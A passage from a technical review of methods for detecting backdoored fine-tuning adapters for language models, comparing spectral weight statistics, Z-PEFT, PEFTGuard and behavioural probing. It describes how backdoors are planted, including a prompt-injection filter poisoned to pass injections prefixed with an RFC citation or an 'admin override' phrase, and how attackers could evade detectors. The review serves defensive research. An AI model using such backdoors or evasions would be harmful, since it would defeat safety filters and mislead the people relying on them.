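Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite two earlier papers in support of their hypothesis, but neither shows that a backdoor concentrates an adapter's update.

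In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for poisoned training images by taking a network's internal representation of every image with a given label and finding the direction along which these representations varied most. Poisoned images tended to lie far out along that direction. When they added mislabelled planes to a set of bird images, the largest singular value of the set rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. Removing the outliers and retraining the network removed the backdoor. These singular values are computed from training examples, which someone who has downloaded an adapter doesn't have.

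Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied the reverse of the hub scenario, where a user trains a clean adapter on a base model that already has a backdoor. They attribute the backdoor's survival to the adapter's singular values, which are far smaller than the base model's, and to its directions, which still overlap with ones that respond to the trigger. Because the adapters they studied were clean, their findings give little indication of what a backdoored adapter looks like.

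Lelle tested the hypothesis on 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, four clean and 30 poisoned. Most measures of how far a few directions dominate an update did little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.64, and Lelle considers the idea of a dominant direction "decisively rejected". Measures of an update's strength did far better. The best was the variation in size-adjusted Frobenius norm across an adapter's 196 updates, with an AUROC of 1.000.

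That claim is too strong, because entropy also measures concentration and was lower in the poisoned adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would predict. Its AUROC was 0.917 for the MLP projections. With only four clean adapters, none of these figures is very secure. The perfect separation is also narrow, with the lowest poisoned adapter only about 1% above the highest clean one.

Lelle's adapters also suggest that the detector examines the wrong projections. Poisoning raised the average norm by 1.9% to 2.9% in the three MLP projections and by 0.4% to 1.4% in the four attention projections. Lelle then ran a poisoned adapter on triggered inputs, replacing one projection's outputs in four consecutive layers with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the MLP down projection's outputs in layers 18 to 21 cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Replacing the value projection's outputs never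 brought it below 47%, whichever layers Lelle chose. Layer 21 was a good layer to examine for this backdoor, but the detector examines only the attention projections there. The replacement experiment used a single pair of adapters, so the pattern may not hold for other backdoors.

### Other differences between the two groups

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues do not state which clean data they mixed with the poisoned examples. If the benign adapters came from eight datasets and the backdoored ones from only one or two, a classifier could learn to recognise the datasets rather than the backdoors. It could also learn to recognise any difference in training length between the two groups.

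Paul's experiments show that this is a realistic concern. Paul trained 14 adapters with direct preference optimisation, using the same number of examples and the same settings apart from planned differences in training length. The training data reversed people's preferences about harmlessness for eight adapters and about helpfulness for the other six. None of the adapters had a trigger. A logistic regression on spectral features separated the two groups without error, though the test used only five adapters. The features included the directions of the singular vectors as well as statistics like those above.

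In a pilot with six adapters, entropy and related measures of shape separated the adapters perfectly, while measures of strength had an AUROC of 0.275. Norms rose steadily with the number of training steps. Together, the five statistics may therefore reflect both an adapter's training data and how long it trained, even when there is no backdoor.

Paul also trained a classifier to separate ordinary fine-tuned adapters from those made with preference optimisation, and tested it on adapters made by a third method. This method computes a steering direction from the model's activations and writes it into the adapter without training. The AUROC was 0.00, because all of these adapters got lower suspicion scores than every preference-trained one. The third method's adapters were also so damaged that the model could no longer write coherent text. The classifier had learned features specific to one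 way of making adapters, which didn't carry over to another.

A fair test would pair each backdoored adapter with a benign one trained on the same clean data with the same settings, so that only the poisoned examples differed. Lelle's collection is closer to this design, since its adapters differ mainly in the number of poisoned examples and the random seed. Concentration was a weak signal on that collection. Pitzalis and colleagues' replication adds to the doubt, because the first version's five-feature design performed close to chance when ranking PADBench adapters.

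Even if the detector does respond to backdoors, the published test covers only adapters similar to those used for calibration. The test adapters have the same two kinds of trigger and the same poisoning rates, and in the first version the benign ones came from four of the calibration datasets. The perfect scores therefore give little indication of how the detector would handle a topic trigger like the one in Hepburn's demonstration, or a backdoor whose answer is more varied than a fixed word.

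### An attacker who knows the detector

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker could train an adapter to spread the malicious change over more directions or projections. They suggest that this would make the backdoor less effective, but they did not measure by how much.

Some evasions might have no downside for the attacker. An adapter that doesn't change the attention projections of layer 21 gives the detector four all-zero updates, for which concentration and entropy are undefined. A defender could refuse to pass such adapters, but honest authors also adapt only some layers or only the MLP block. If the detector computes $\Delta W$ as $BA$ alone, as the first version does, an attacker could also lower the two measures of strength by moving scale from $B$ to $\alpha$.

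### False alarms on a hub

Suppose the doubts about the test are unfounded, and adapters on a hub resemble those in the collection. As with PEFTGuard, a perfect score on 50 benign adapters still says little about rare errors. If the true false positive rate is $f$, the chance of no false alarms among 50 benign adapters is $(1-f)^{50}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058.$$

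At 95% confidence, the result is therefore compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 5.8%. For the first version, which had one false alarm in 50, the corresponding bound is about 9.1%.

On a hub with 100,000 adapters, of which 100 have backdoors, a false positive rate of 5.8% would lead the detector to flag about 5,800 of the 99,900 benign adapters. Even if it caught all 100 backdoored ones, only about one in 59 flagged adapters would have a backdoor. The next table repeats the calculation for lower rates. Its last column gives the number of benign adapters a detector would have to scan without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false positive rate is no higher than the one listed.

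| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flagged adapters with a backdoor | Benign test adapters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | about 5,800 | 1.7% | 50 |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 50% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 91% | about 30,000 |

Across the three model families, none of the 150 benign adapters raised a false alarm, which lowers the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to about 2%, or about 2,000 per 100,000 benign adapters. But this bound applies to the average of three separate detectors, and one of them could be worse. If fewer than one in 1,000 adapters have a backdoor, an even smaller share of the flagged adapters will have one.

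A detector with a 5.8% false positive rate could still be useful as a first filter, because it would cut the number of adapters that need a slower examination from 100,000 to about 5,900. But it would have to catch nearly all the backdoors, because nobody would look again at the adapters it passes. Catching 50 out of 50 is compatible with missing up to 5.8% of backdoored adapters, and that bound applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test.

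## Z-PEFT: detecting attacks absent from the training set

An unknown author can choose any trigger, dataset, rank and adapter type, and nothing in the file reliably reveals the attack. Even a defender with an excellent detector for each known attack would not know which one to use. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore argue that a single detector has to cover every setting, including those it was not trained on. They call each combination of base model, adapter type, rank, dataset and attack a task, and test the detector on tasks absent from its training set.

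Like the one-layer detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the Z-PEFT detector applies logistic regression to spectral statistics, but it computes them for every attention head in every layer. It ranks adapters well when only the attack is new. It does much worse on one unfamiliar kind of backdoor, and it ranks adapters of one unfamiliar type in nearly reverse order, generally scoring clean ones as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

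### One spectrum per attention head

An attention layer is split into parallel heads, each with its own rows of the query and value projections. In Llama-2-7B, each of the 32 heads has 128 of the 4096 rows. Pitzalis and colleagues reason that a backdoor must override the model's usual behaviour and that the model learns it from a few influential examples, so the change may be concentrated in a few places. Statistics for a whole projection could hide such a change.

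Suppose that all 32 heads in a projection respond to the same four input directions. In 31 of them, the update has singular values (2, 2, 2, 2). The last head contains a backdoor, and its singular values are (6, 1, 1, 1). The largest value is 67% of that head's total, compared with 25% for each of the others. For the whole projection, the squares of the values add across heads, giving singular values of about 12.6, 11.2, 11.2 and 11.2. The largest is only 27% of the total, so the backdoor is almost invisible.

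Z-PEFT works as follows:

1. Take the rows of $B$ that belong to head $h$, written $B_h$. The update to that head is $\Delta W_h = B_h A$.
2. Find its singular values with the QR shortcut, which avoids forming $\Delta W_h$.
3. Reduce them to 16 numbers. These are the eight largest singular values, the sum of all the values, the sum of their squares and its square root, the largest value's share of the total, the entropy, the kurtosis and two estimates of how many directions matter.
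4. Do this for the query update, the value update and, where their shapes match, the sum of the two.
5. Put all the numbers in a fixed order, standardise them and apply logistic regression.

The two estimates in step 3 are the stable rank, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, and the effective rank, $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the singular values normalized to sum to 1. For singular values (8, 1, 1, 0), the stable rank is 1.03 and the effective rank is 1.9. For (3, 3, 2, 2), they are 2.9 and 3.9. Z-PEFT computes kurtosis over the singular values, not the matrix entries, so it uses no information about directions.

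For Llama-2-7B, the procedure produces 32 × 32 × 3 × 16 = 49,152 numbers per adapter, far more than the number of adapters in a typical training set. A classifier with that many weights could fit its training set perfectly by coincidence. To limit this, Pitzalis and colleagues penalize large weights and choose the penalty's strength by repeatedly training on part of the training set and testing on the rest.

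### Storage and running time

PEFTGuard's input for one Llama-2-7B adapter is 4 GiB, so 850 training adapters need about 3.3 TiB. The Z-PEFT features for the same adapters need 164 MiB, roughly 21,000 times less. On a machine with 56 cores and 120 GiB of memory, Pitzalis and colleagues extracted the features in 27 minutes and fitted the classifier in another four. The one-layer detector took 90 seconds in total. PEFTGuard had to reload adapters from disk throughout training and used up the 24 hours the researchers allowed.

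Scanning the test adapters took 14 minutes with Z-PEFT, 73 minutes with PEFTGuard and 40 seconds with the one-layer detector. Nearly all of Z-PEFT's time was spent extracting features, which a hub would have to do only once per adapter. Classification took about a second, so a hub could rescan its whole collection with little computation whenever someone improved the classifier.

### From one attack to another

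The easiest zero-shot test uses adapters that classify AG News articles by topic, taken from Sun and colleagues' PADBench collection. The detector is trained on one of four attacks and tested on another. The table gives the AUROC for Z-PEFT, then for PEFTGuard.

| Trained on | InsertSent | RIPPLES | Syntactic | StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.851 | 0.917 / 0.892 | 0.882 / 0.965 |
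| RIPPLES | 0.903 / 0.670 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.776 / 0.722 | 0.894 / 0.662 |
| Syntactic | 0.880 / 0.845 | 0.601 / 0.828 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.959 / 0.986 |
| StyleBkd | 0.952 / 0.718 | 0.872 / 0.795 | 0.996 / 0.849 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

The PEFTGuard figures are those Sun and colleagues published. The Z-PEFT paper appears to print them with the training and test attacks swapped, so the table restores the original order. With either order, Z-PEFT has a higher AUROC than PEFTGuard in 8 of the 12 transfers to a new attack, and its mean is 0.872, compared with 0.815 for PEFTGuard.

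This lead depends on the training attack. After training on RIPPLES or StyleBkd, Z-PEFT averages 0.90 on new attacks, compared with 0.74 for PEFTGuard. After training on InsertSent or Syntactic, PEFTGuard scores higher, at 0.89 compared with 0.84 for Z-PEFT. Z-PEFT's worst result, 0.601, came from training on altered sentence structures and testing on a rare-word trigger. A defender can't know in advance which training attack will transfer best to an adapter from an unknown source.

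The one-layer detector had a mean AUROC of 0.479 on new attacks, slightly worse than guessing. The novelty of the attacks can't be the main cause, because the detector did little better when it was trained and tested on the same attack. In those tests, its AUROC was 0.452 for RIPPLES, 0.413 for Syntactic and 0.640 for StyleBkd.

The comparison also put this detector at a disadvantage. Pitzalis and colleagues describe using the first version, which takes five statistics from the pooled updates of layer 21, rather than the later version, which uses 20. The adapters they tested change only two of the four projections the detector was designed to pool. They also have rank 256, while the detector was designed for rank 16, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues warn that a higher rank lets the backdoor blend into ordinary fine-tuning noise. The results are good evidence that the first version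 does not generalize to PADBench, but the later version has not been tested on these adapters.

### One attack held out

In a second test, a single detector learns from three AG News attacks together and must detect the fourth. This is closer to what a defender would do, because nobody has to choose the best training attack. The table also includes the strongest PEFTGuard variant, for which Sun and colleagues used contrastive training and averaged the weights of three classifiers.

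| Held-out attack | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24 hours | PEFTGuard, strongest variant | One-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Mean | 0.943 | 0.840 | about 0.96 | 0.468 |

On every attack, Z-PEFT beats the PEFTGuard that was trained for 24 hours, by 0.10 on average. Much of that gap probably comes from the time limit. For each held-out attack, this PEFTGuard, trained on three attacks, did worse than one that Sun and colleagues had trained on a single well-chosen attack. Three attacks should contain at least as much useful information as one, so 24 hours was most likely too short to finish the training.

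The strongest variant's mean is 0.02 higher than Z-PEFT's, though Z-PEFT is better on InsertSent and equal on StyleBkd. The figures come from experiments with different test sets and training budgets, so this difference isn't enough to tell which detector ranks adapters better. Z-PEFT's saving in computation is much clearer, since it gets close to the best published ranking in half an hour on ordinary processors.

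The four attacks share one set of benign adapters, so neither test measures how Z-PEFT would score a harmless adapter for another purpose, such as poetry or tax advice.

### Mixed settings

Pitzalis and colleagues then trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of datasets, attacks, adapter types and ranks, leaving out one setting at a time. The middle column below gives the AUROC when the training set included other adapters from the same setting.

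| Setting | Included in training | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| AG News, InsertSent | 0.983 | 0.936 |
| AG News, RIPPLES | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| AG News, Syntactic | 0.987 | 0.878 |
| AG News, StyleBkd | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Toxic output after one unusual word ("Alpaca") | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Toxic output after varying sentences, rank 256 ("Hard") | 1.000 | 0.887 |

The Alpaca result is the most relevant to scanning an adapter from an unknown source. Z-PEFT ranks the adapters perfectly when its training set includes examples of this backdoor, but is only moderately better than guessing when they are held out. This happens even though the training set still contains the Hard attack, which also produces toxic text and uses similar instructions. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in attack style. Another possible cause is that the Alpaca attack has its own benign adapters, so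 holding it out probably left both its backdoored and benign adapters out of training. The published results don't separate the two explanations.

More varied training did not always help. On Syntactic, Z-PEFT's AUROC was 0.996 after training on StyleBkd alone, 0.910 after training on the other three AG News attacks and 0.878 after training on the mixture. On the Hard attack at rank 256, the AUROC was above 0.999 after training on the same attack at other ranks, but 0.887 after training on the mixture. A single general detector may therefore be less accurate on some attacks than a specialised one.

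Z-PEFT still detected backdoors well when only the adapter's rank was new. When Pitzalis and colleagues held out one rank of the Hard attack at a time, the AUROC was at least 0.98 for ranks up to 1024 and 0.96 for rank 2048. When they held out plain LoRA, QLoRA, LoRA+ or DoRA, it was at least 0.99. The DoRA result was this high even though Z-PEFT reads only $B$ and $A$ and ignores DoRA's learned lengths.

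With AdaLoRA held out, Z-PEFT's AUROC was 0.263, meaning it usually scored a benign adapter as more suspicious than a backdoored one. With AdaLoRA in the training set, the AUROC was 1.000. PEFTGuard also ranks these adapters backwards, although it uses raw matrix entries instead of spectral statistics. Such different classifiers are unlikely to share a flaw by chance, so the cause probably lies in the adapters. AdaLoRA's variable rank and the weakness of these backdoors are still the likely explanations, but this test can't distinguish between them.

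No test used adapters for a base model absent from the training set, although the base model is part of what defines a task. Z-PEFT reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on adapters for each of Qwen1.5-7B, Flan-T5-XL, Llama-2-13B and RoBERTa-base, but in each case it had been trained on adapters for the same model. The length of its input depends on the base model's number of layers and heads, so, like PEFTGuard, it needs a new set of labelled adapters for each base-model shape.

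### From ranking to decisions

Pitzalis and colleagues report accuracies of 89% to 97% for the four held-out AG News attacks, but a defender couldn't reproduce them because the threshold depends on knowing how many test adapters have backdoors. For the same reason, these figures can't be compared with those for PEFTGuard, which used a threshold fixed in advance and often had accuracies of 50% to 65% on new attacks.

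If the scores of benign and backdoored adapters follow normal distributions with equal spread, then at an AUROC of 0.943, a threshold that flags 1% of benign adapters would catch about 46% of backdoored ones. On a hub with 200,000 adapters, 200 of them backdoored, the detector would find about 93 of the 200 and raise about 2,000 false alarms. At the Alpaca attack's AUROC of 0.635, with the same 1% threshold, it would find about seven. Real scores may not follow normal distributions, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

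### No universal signature

To find out what Z-PEFT relies on, Pitzalis and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's output among its input features. For logistic regression the division is simple. Feature $j$ contributes

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(z_j - \bar z_j),$$

where $w_j$ is its learned weight, $z_j$ its value for this adapter and $\bar z_j$ its average value. Positive contributions push the verdict toward "backdoored" and negative ones toward "benign".

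Contributions to the score were spread across layers and heads, although the value projection had the largest share overall. The most influential combinations of layer, head, projection and statistic were mostly in the value projections of layers 20 and 26, but none contributed more than about 0.17 on average. The total score can be far larger in magnitude. The threshold is zero, and one backdoored adapter of rank 1024 scored 16.3 while a benign one scored −15.6.

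The important statistics also varied by attack. For RIPPLES they were mainly the largest singular value's share and the kurtosis, while for AdaLoRA the stable rank mattered most. Measures of shape generally contributed more than measures of strength, whereas in Lelle's collection measures of strength contributed more.

This is evidence against a universal spectral signature, at least in these adapters. The classifier combines several weak signals, and a new attack can change which signals are informative or even reverse their direction, as with AdaLoRA. SHAP describes only what this classifier uses, so a statistic with a large contribution could reflect how the researchers made the adapters rather than the backdoor.

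### Attackers who know the detector

Pitzalis and colleagues did not test an attacker who shapes an adapter to resemble benign ones. The logistic regression's weights would help such an attacker by showing exactly which changes in the statistics lower the score. It is unclear how much of the backdoor would survive those changes. In the comparable experiment on PEFTGuard, many altered adapters evaded detection with most of the backdoor intact.

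An attacker could also put the backdoor in the MLP block, which neither Z-PEFT nor PEFTGuard examines. Extending Z-PEFT to the MLP matrices looks feasible, but their updates can't be split by attention head, and PADBench has no training adapters that modify these matrices. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes another attack absent from PADBench. It takes effect on a particular compressed version of the base model and leaves the adapter's weight statistics close to those of benign adapters.

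### Reading weights without a training set

A detector that isn't trained on labelled adapters can't overfit to the attacks in a training set. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods that need only the base model and the suspect one. Its best weight-based method finds the strongest output directions of the weight change and translates each into a ranked list of words, using a matrix that estimates how the remaining layers would carry that direction to the model's output. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of the lists.

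The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning for one of them. They then trained a second version of each resulting model to leave little trace on ordinary text. In 11 of these 12 settings, the method's top ten words included one that named the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues stress that this score is not a detector, because computing it requires knowing the word to look for. An auditor would have to read the lists and judge whether anything in them is suspicious.

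They also trained control models on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. A related trigger-search method ranked the trigger just as highly in these controls, so a high rank shows that a model learned to recognize the trigger, not necessarily that it has a backdoor. PADBench has no such controls, so a classifier trained on it could make the same mistake.

The method can miss backdoors in adapters because it examines only the matrices that write into the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Petrowitsch and colleagues could hide a backdoor from it by training only matrices that read from that stream. Most PADBench adapters train only the query and value projections, which read from the stream, so they would evade the method even if their makers weren't trying to.

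### Soft prompts, prefixes and bottleneck adapters

Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard both need a $\Delta W$, which soft prompts and prefixes don't have. A soft prompt of 20 vectors for a model of width 4096 contains 81,920 numbers, few enough to feed directly to a classifier. But the vectors may not correspond to words a person could inspect.

A bottleneck adapter, the small extra layer that "adapter" meant before LoRA, is more similar to LoRA. It changes a vector $h$ into

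$$h + W_{\text{up}}\, f(W_{\text{down}}\, h),$$

where $W_{\text{down}}$ shrinks the vector, $W_{\text{up}}$ restores its size and $f$ is a nonlinear function. Without $f$, the product $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$ would act like $BA$. With $f$ in between, the product no longer determines what the layer does, so its singular values may be misleading. A scanner would have to treat the two matrices separately and ignore the order of the units between them, which an author can shuffle without changing the output.

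Attackers can use at least some of these modules. *BadPrompt* (2022) presents backdoor attacks on continuous prompts, also called soft prompts. No published scanner appears to judge whether a soft prompt or prefix from an unknown author is backdoored. There is too little evidence to draw a conclusion about bottleneck adapters, and no result for Z-PEFT or PEFTGuard covers them.

The closest defence, *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023), addresses the opposite problem: it assumes that the base model is malicious and the user trains a clean prompt for it. In the attacks it studies, a trigger forces the base model to output a particular vector whatever the task. LMSanitator adds trainable vectors to ordinary sentences and adjusts them until the output becomes abnormal in this way. It was tested on 960 models, half of them backdoored, and classified 92.8% correctly. If the base model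 is clean and the prompt is malicious, scanning the base model will not reveal the backdoor.

In principle, a defender could build a dataset like PADBench for soft prompts and train a classifier on it, but the classifier would probably also struggle with unfamiliar attacks. A more general option is to run the model with and without the module attached and compare the outputs, since the procedure is the same for a soft prompt, a bottleneck adapter or a LoRA.

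## Probing an adapter's behaviour against its base model

A defender can run the same input through the base model with and without the adapter. If the model always picks its most likely next token, the adapter must have caused any difference between the two outputs. The test doesn't require a collection of labelled adapters. The results are harder to interpret, because people download adapters to change a model's behaviour, so most differences are legitimate. A backdoor also has little or no effect unless the input contains the trigger or something close to it, and the defender doesn't know the trigger.

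A defender can rarely test every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, testing each token as a trigger on 60 prompts takes 9 million runs, and there are 22.5 billion two-token combinations. Scanners for image adapters search a whole vocabulary, but the trigger for a language model may be a phrase, a style or a topic. The defender therefore has to hope that the backdoor also responds to inputs its maker didn't intend. In a May 2026 study, Lelle measured how often this happens and built a detector based on it.

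### A backdoored filter for prompt injections

A prompt injection is text written to make a language model disregard its instructions. Lelle trained rank-16 adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct into a filter that labels each user prompt "injection" or "benign". The dataset has 546 training prompts and 116 test prompts, 60 of them injections. To plant the backdoor, Lelle added copies of injection prompts to the training data, each starting with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and labelled "benign". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.) Anyone who knows the phrase can then get an injection past the filter.

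With 25 poisoned copies, the backdoor worked on all 60 test injections. Clean accuracy was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter with no poisoned examples. With 15 copies, the backdoor worked on 31% of injections on average. Between 15 and 25 copies, the result depended heavily on the random seed, which determined which prompts Lelle copied, the starting weights and the order of the training data.

### Inputs near the trigger

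Lelle then put 42 prefixes, including the trained trigger, in front of the test injections to see which set off the backdoor. The table gives the share of injections that passed as benign, for one adapter on each of two base models. Both adapters were trained with 25 poisoned examples containing the same trigger.

| Prefix | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The trained trigger | 100% | 97% |
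| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 26% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 81% | 27% |
| Other technical standards with a section number | 20% | 48% |
| Legal citations | 3% | 48% |
| Rare, meaningless phrases | 3% | 22% |

The Qwen adapter had learned to respond to the token "RFC" followed by a number. It barely responded to similarly structured citations of other standards, so a defender who tried a few of those would probably see only a weak effect.

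From the same data, the Llama adapter had instead learned to respond to prefixes that began with "per", the first word of the trigger. Lowercase "per" followed by a space worked 96% of the time, but uppercase "PER" worked only 8%. Even "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a meaningless control, worked 90% of the time, because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into tokens that start with the same "per".

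Lelle has no explanation for why the two models learned to respond to different tokens, so a defender who guesses the general kind of phrase still can't predict which part of the trigger matters. This imprecision is also a flaw for the attacker, who can try to reduce it. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* lists high false trigger rates among the weaknesses of earlier attacks and combines poisoned and clean adapters to make a backdoor stealthier.

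### Two statistics from a list of probes

The detector uses a fixed list of $m$ prefixes, or probes. For each probe $p$, let $r_p$ be the share of known injections that the filter labels "benign" when they begin with $p$. Two numbers summarise the list:

$$\text{mean attack rate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p, \qquad \text{outlier gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

Suppose five probes have rates of 0.90, 0.05, 0.05, 0 and 0. The mean attack rate is 0.20 and the outlier gap is 0.70, which is typical of a backdoor that responds to one narrow kind of input. If the rates are 0.90, 0.80, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, the mean is 0.85 but the gap is only 0.05. A test that used the gap alone would miss a backdoor that responds to almost everything.

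Lelle compares each suspect adapter with clean adapters for the same task, and neither statistic uses the base model's own answers. This comparison accounts for legitimate differences from the base model, because the clean adapters have changed it in the same intended way. However, the defender has to train or find those clean adapters.

### Detection with and without related probes

The main test used the same 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B as Lelle's test of spectral statistics. Four were clean, each with a different seed. The other 30 were backdoored using 15 to 24 poisoned examples, with three seeds for each number of examples. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters and counted how many backdoored adapters exceeded it.

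| Probes | Outlier gap: AUROC, caught | Mean attack rate: AUROC, caught |
|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger and five other RFC citations | 1.000, 30 of 30 | 1.000, 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | 1.000, 30 of 30 | 1.000, 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC citation | 0.908, 25 of 30 | 0.925, 26 of 30 |

Removing the exact trigger did not affect detection as long as other RFC citations remained. Without any RFC citations, the detector still caught every adapter with 20 or more poisoned examples, mainly because those adapters responded a little to citations of other standards. The adapters it missed all had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and at those levels the backdoor worked only 31% to 56% of the time on average. Only one of the two statistics failed to detect some of these adapters, so a rule that flags an adapter when either statistic detects it would have missed three.

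The detection rates are encouraging, but the thresholds are fragile. The detector raised no false alarms only because Lelle set its thresholds on the same four clean adapters it was tested on. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring highest on a given statistic, and so of raising a false alarm. With 20 probes, the threshold for the outlier gap is 0.025. If the other probes have no effect, a single probe can exceed this by getting two of the 60 injections past the filter.

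Lelle's data include a false alarm. In a later experiment with a longer list of about 45 probes, a clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.031, above the threshold, although its mean attack rate was normal. A longer list makes it more likely that one probe will score high by chance, so each list needs its own threshold.

### A longer trigger

That later experiment used a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". It worked 79% of the time on average across three adapters, each trained with 25 poisoned examples. These adapters did not rely on a single token. Changing the verb or the last character of the code barely weakened the backdoor, while putting the trigger in capital letters roughly halved its success rate. Unrelated prefixes worked at most 3% of the time.

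When the probes included the new trigger and close variants, the outlier gap was between 0.64 and 0.83 for the three backdoored adapters. Without them, it was 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter, so the gap could not distinguish the backdoored adapters from the clean one. The mean attack rate did slightly better, with two of the three adapters above the threshold and the third at it. A defender with a sensible list of citations, authority claims and rare phrases would be unlikely to find this backdoor reliably.

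Searching for a prefix that flips the filter's answers avoids the need for a list of likely triggers. Lelle tried this with a simplified version of Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs triggers by optimisation. It generated 64 random six-token prefixes, then improved the best by changing one token at a time. It had an AUROC of 1.000 on three clean and three backdoored adapters. However, all three backdoored adapters had the RFC trigger, so it is unclear whether random search would find a longer phrase. Lelle also describes these adapters as fully backdoored, but the main experiment found 31% attack success with 15 poisoned examples, the same number these adapters had.

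### The spread of update norms

Lelle's best weight statistic on the 1.5B model was the spread of update norms across an adapter's 196 updates, one for each of seven projections in 28 layers. For update $j$, with $d_j$ rows and $k_j$ columns, the normalised norm is

$$n_j = \frac{\lVert B_jA_j\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_j k_j}}.$$

This measures the typical size of an entry, so large and small matrices can be compared. The statistic is the standard deviation of the 196 values. It gave perfect separation on the 1.5B model, but not on every other model.

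| Base model | Clean and poisoned adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 and 30 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 and 19 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Not reported | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 and 3 | 0.56 |

The 14B result comes from a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, evidently by Lelle, and the comment does not give the number of adapters. The commenter treats the failure at 7B as specific to models of that size rather than part of a trend. This is a guess, because there was only one base model at each size.

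The immediate cause of the failure is clearer. On the 1.5B model, poisoning raised the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the 7B model, it raised it by only about a quarter of that standard deviation, so the random seed affected the statistic far more than the poison did. None of the 19 weight statistics Lelle tried on the 7B adapters had an AUROC above 0.70.

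On the Llama model, the average norm perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones, but the spread did not. With three adapters in each group, a statistic that contains no information has a one in 20 chance of placing all the poisoned adapters above all the clean ones. Lelle tried many statistics and four of them separated the groups, but three of the four are averages of the same kind of norm, so those three are hardly independent evidence.

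The threshold also depends on rank. Lelle applied the rank-16 threshold to adapters of other ranks for the same 1.5B model. At rank 8 it missed all three poisoned adapters, and at rank 32 it flagged all three clean ones. A defender can usually read the rank from the configuration file, but still needs clean adapters of that rank to set the threshold.

The weight statistic and the probes measure slightly different things. One adapter was trained with only five poisoned examples, and its trigger had no effect on any test injection. The probes correctly rated it harmless, but its spread of norms was higher than that of every clean adapter. As with PEFTGuard and the weak AdaLoRA backdoors, the weights showed traces of poisoned training whether or not the backdoor worked. This difference was useful on the 1.5B model, where the spread of norms caught all six adapters that one or both probe statistics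 missed without RFC citations.

### Replacing activations to locate the backdoor

Lelle used activation patching to replace the down-projection outputs in layers 18 to 21 with those of a clean adapter. This reduced the trigger response from 22 of the 30 inputs (0.733) to one (0.033). Replacing the outputs of the gate projection, another part of the MLP block, in layers 17 to 20 reduced it to three inputs.

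An earlier draft of the study suggested that the backdoor operated in the gate projection, because poisoning increased that projection's norm the most. But patching showed that the down projection had a larger effect on the backdoor, even though its norm grew less. A large weight change is therefore an unreliable guide to where a backdoor operates. Patching can't serve as a scanner because it requires the trigger and a matching clean adapter.

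### How far the behavioural test transfers

Lelle concludes that the behavioural test transfers to new base models without adjustment, while the weight test needs recalibration for each one. The results support the conclusion about the weight test and suggest that recalibration is not always enough. Even after Lelle recalibrated for the 7B model, the best statistic caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters at a threshold with no false alarms.

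There is less evidence for the behavioural test. With the thresholds from the 1.5B model, it correctly classified one clean and six poisoned adapters on Qwen 2.5 7B, and one clean and three poisoned adapters on Llama 3.2 1B. The poisoned adapters were easy to detect, with outlier gaps of at least 0.168 against a threshold of 0.025. But two clean adapters are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate, and the threshold can fail even on the original base model, where one clean adapter had a gap of 0.031.

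Both transfer tests also kept the task, dataset and trigger the same, and their probes still included RFC citations. On Llama, the probes without RFC citations worked just as well, but only because many of them happened to begin with "per". Lelle also claims that the behavioural test transfers across ranks, but reports probe statistics only for rank 16. The results support the narrower conclusion that a probe close to the trigger exposes the backdoor on several base models. They don't show that a defender can choose such a probe without knowing the trigger.

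### Comparing outputs and activations on ordinary text

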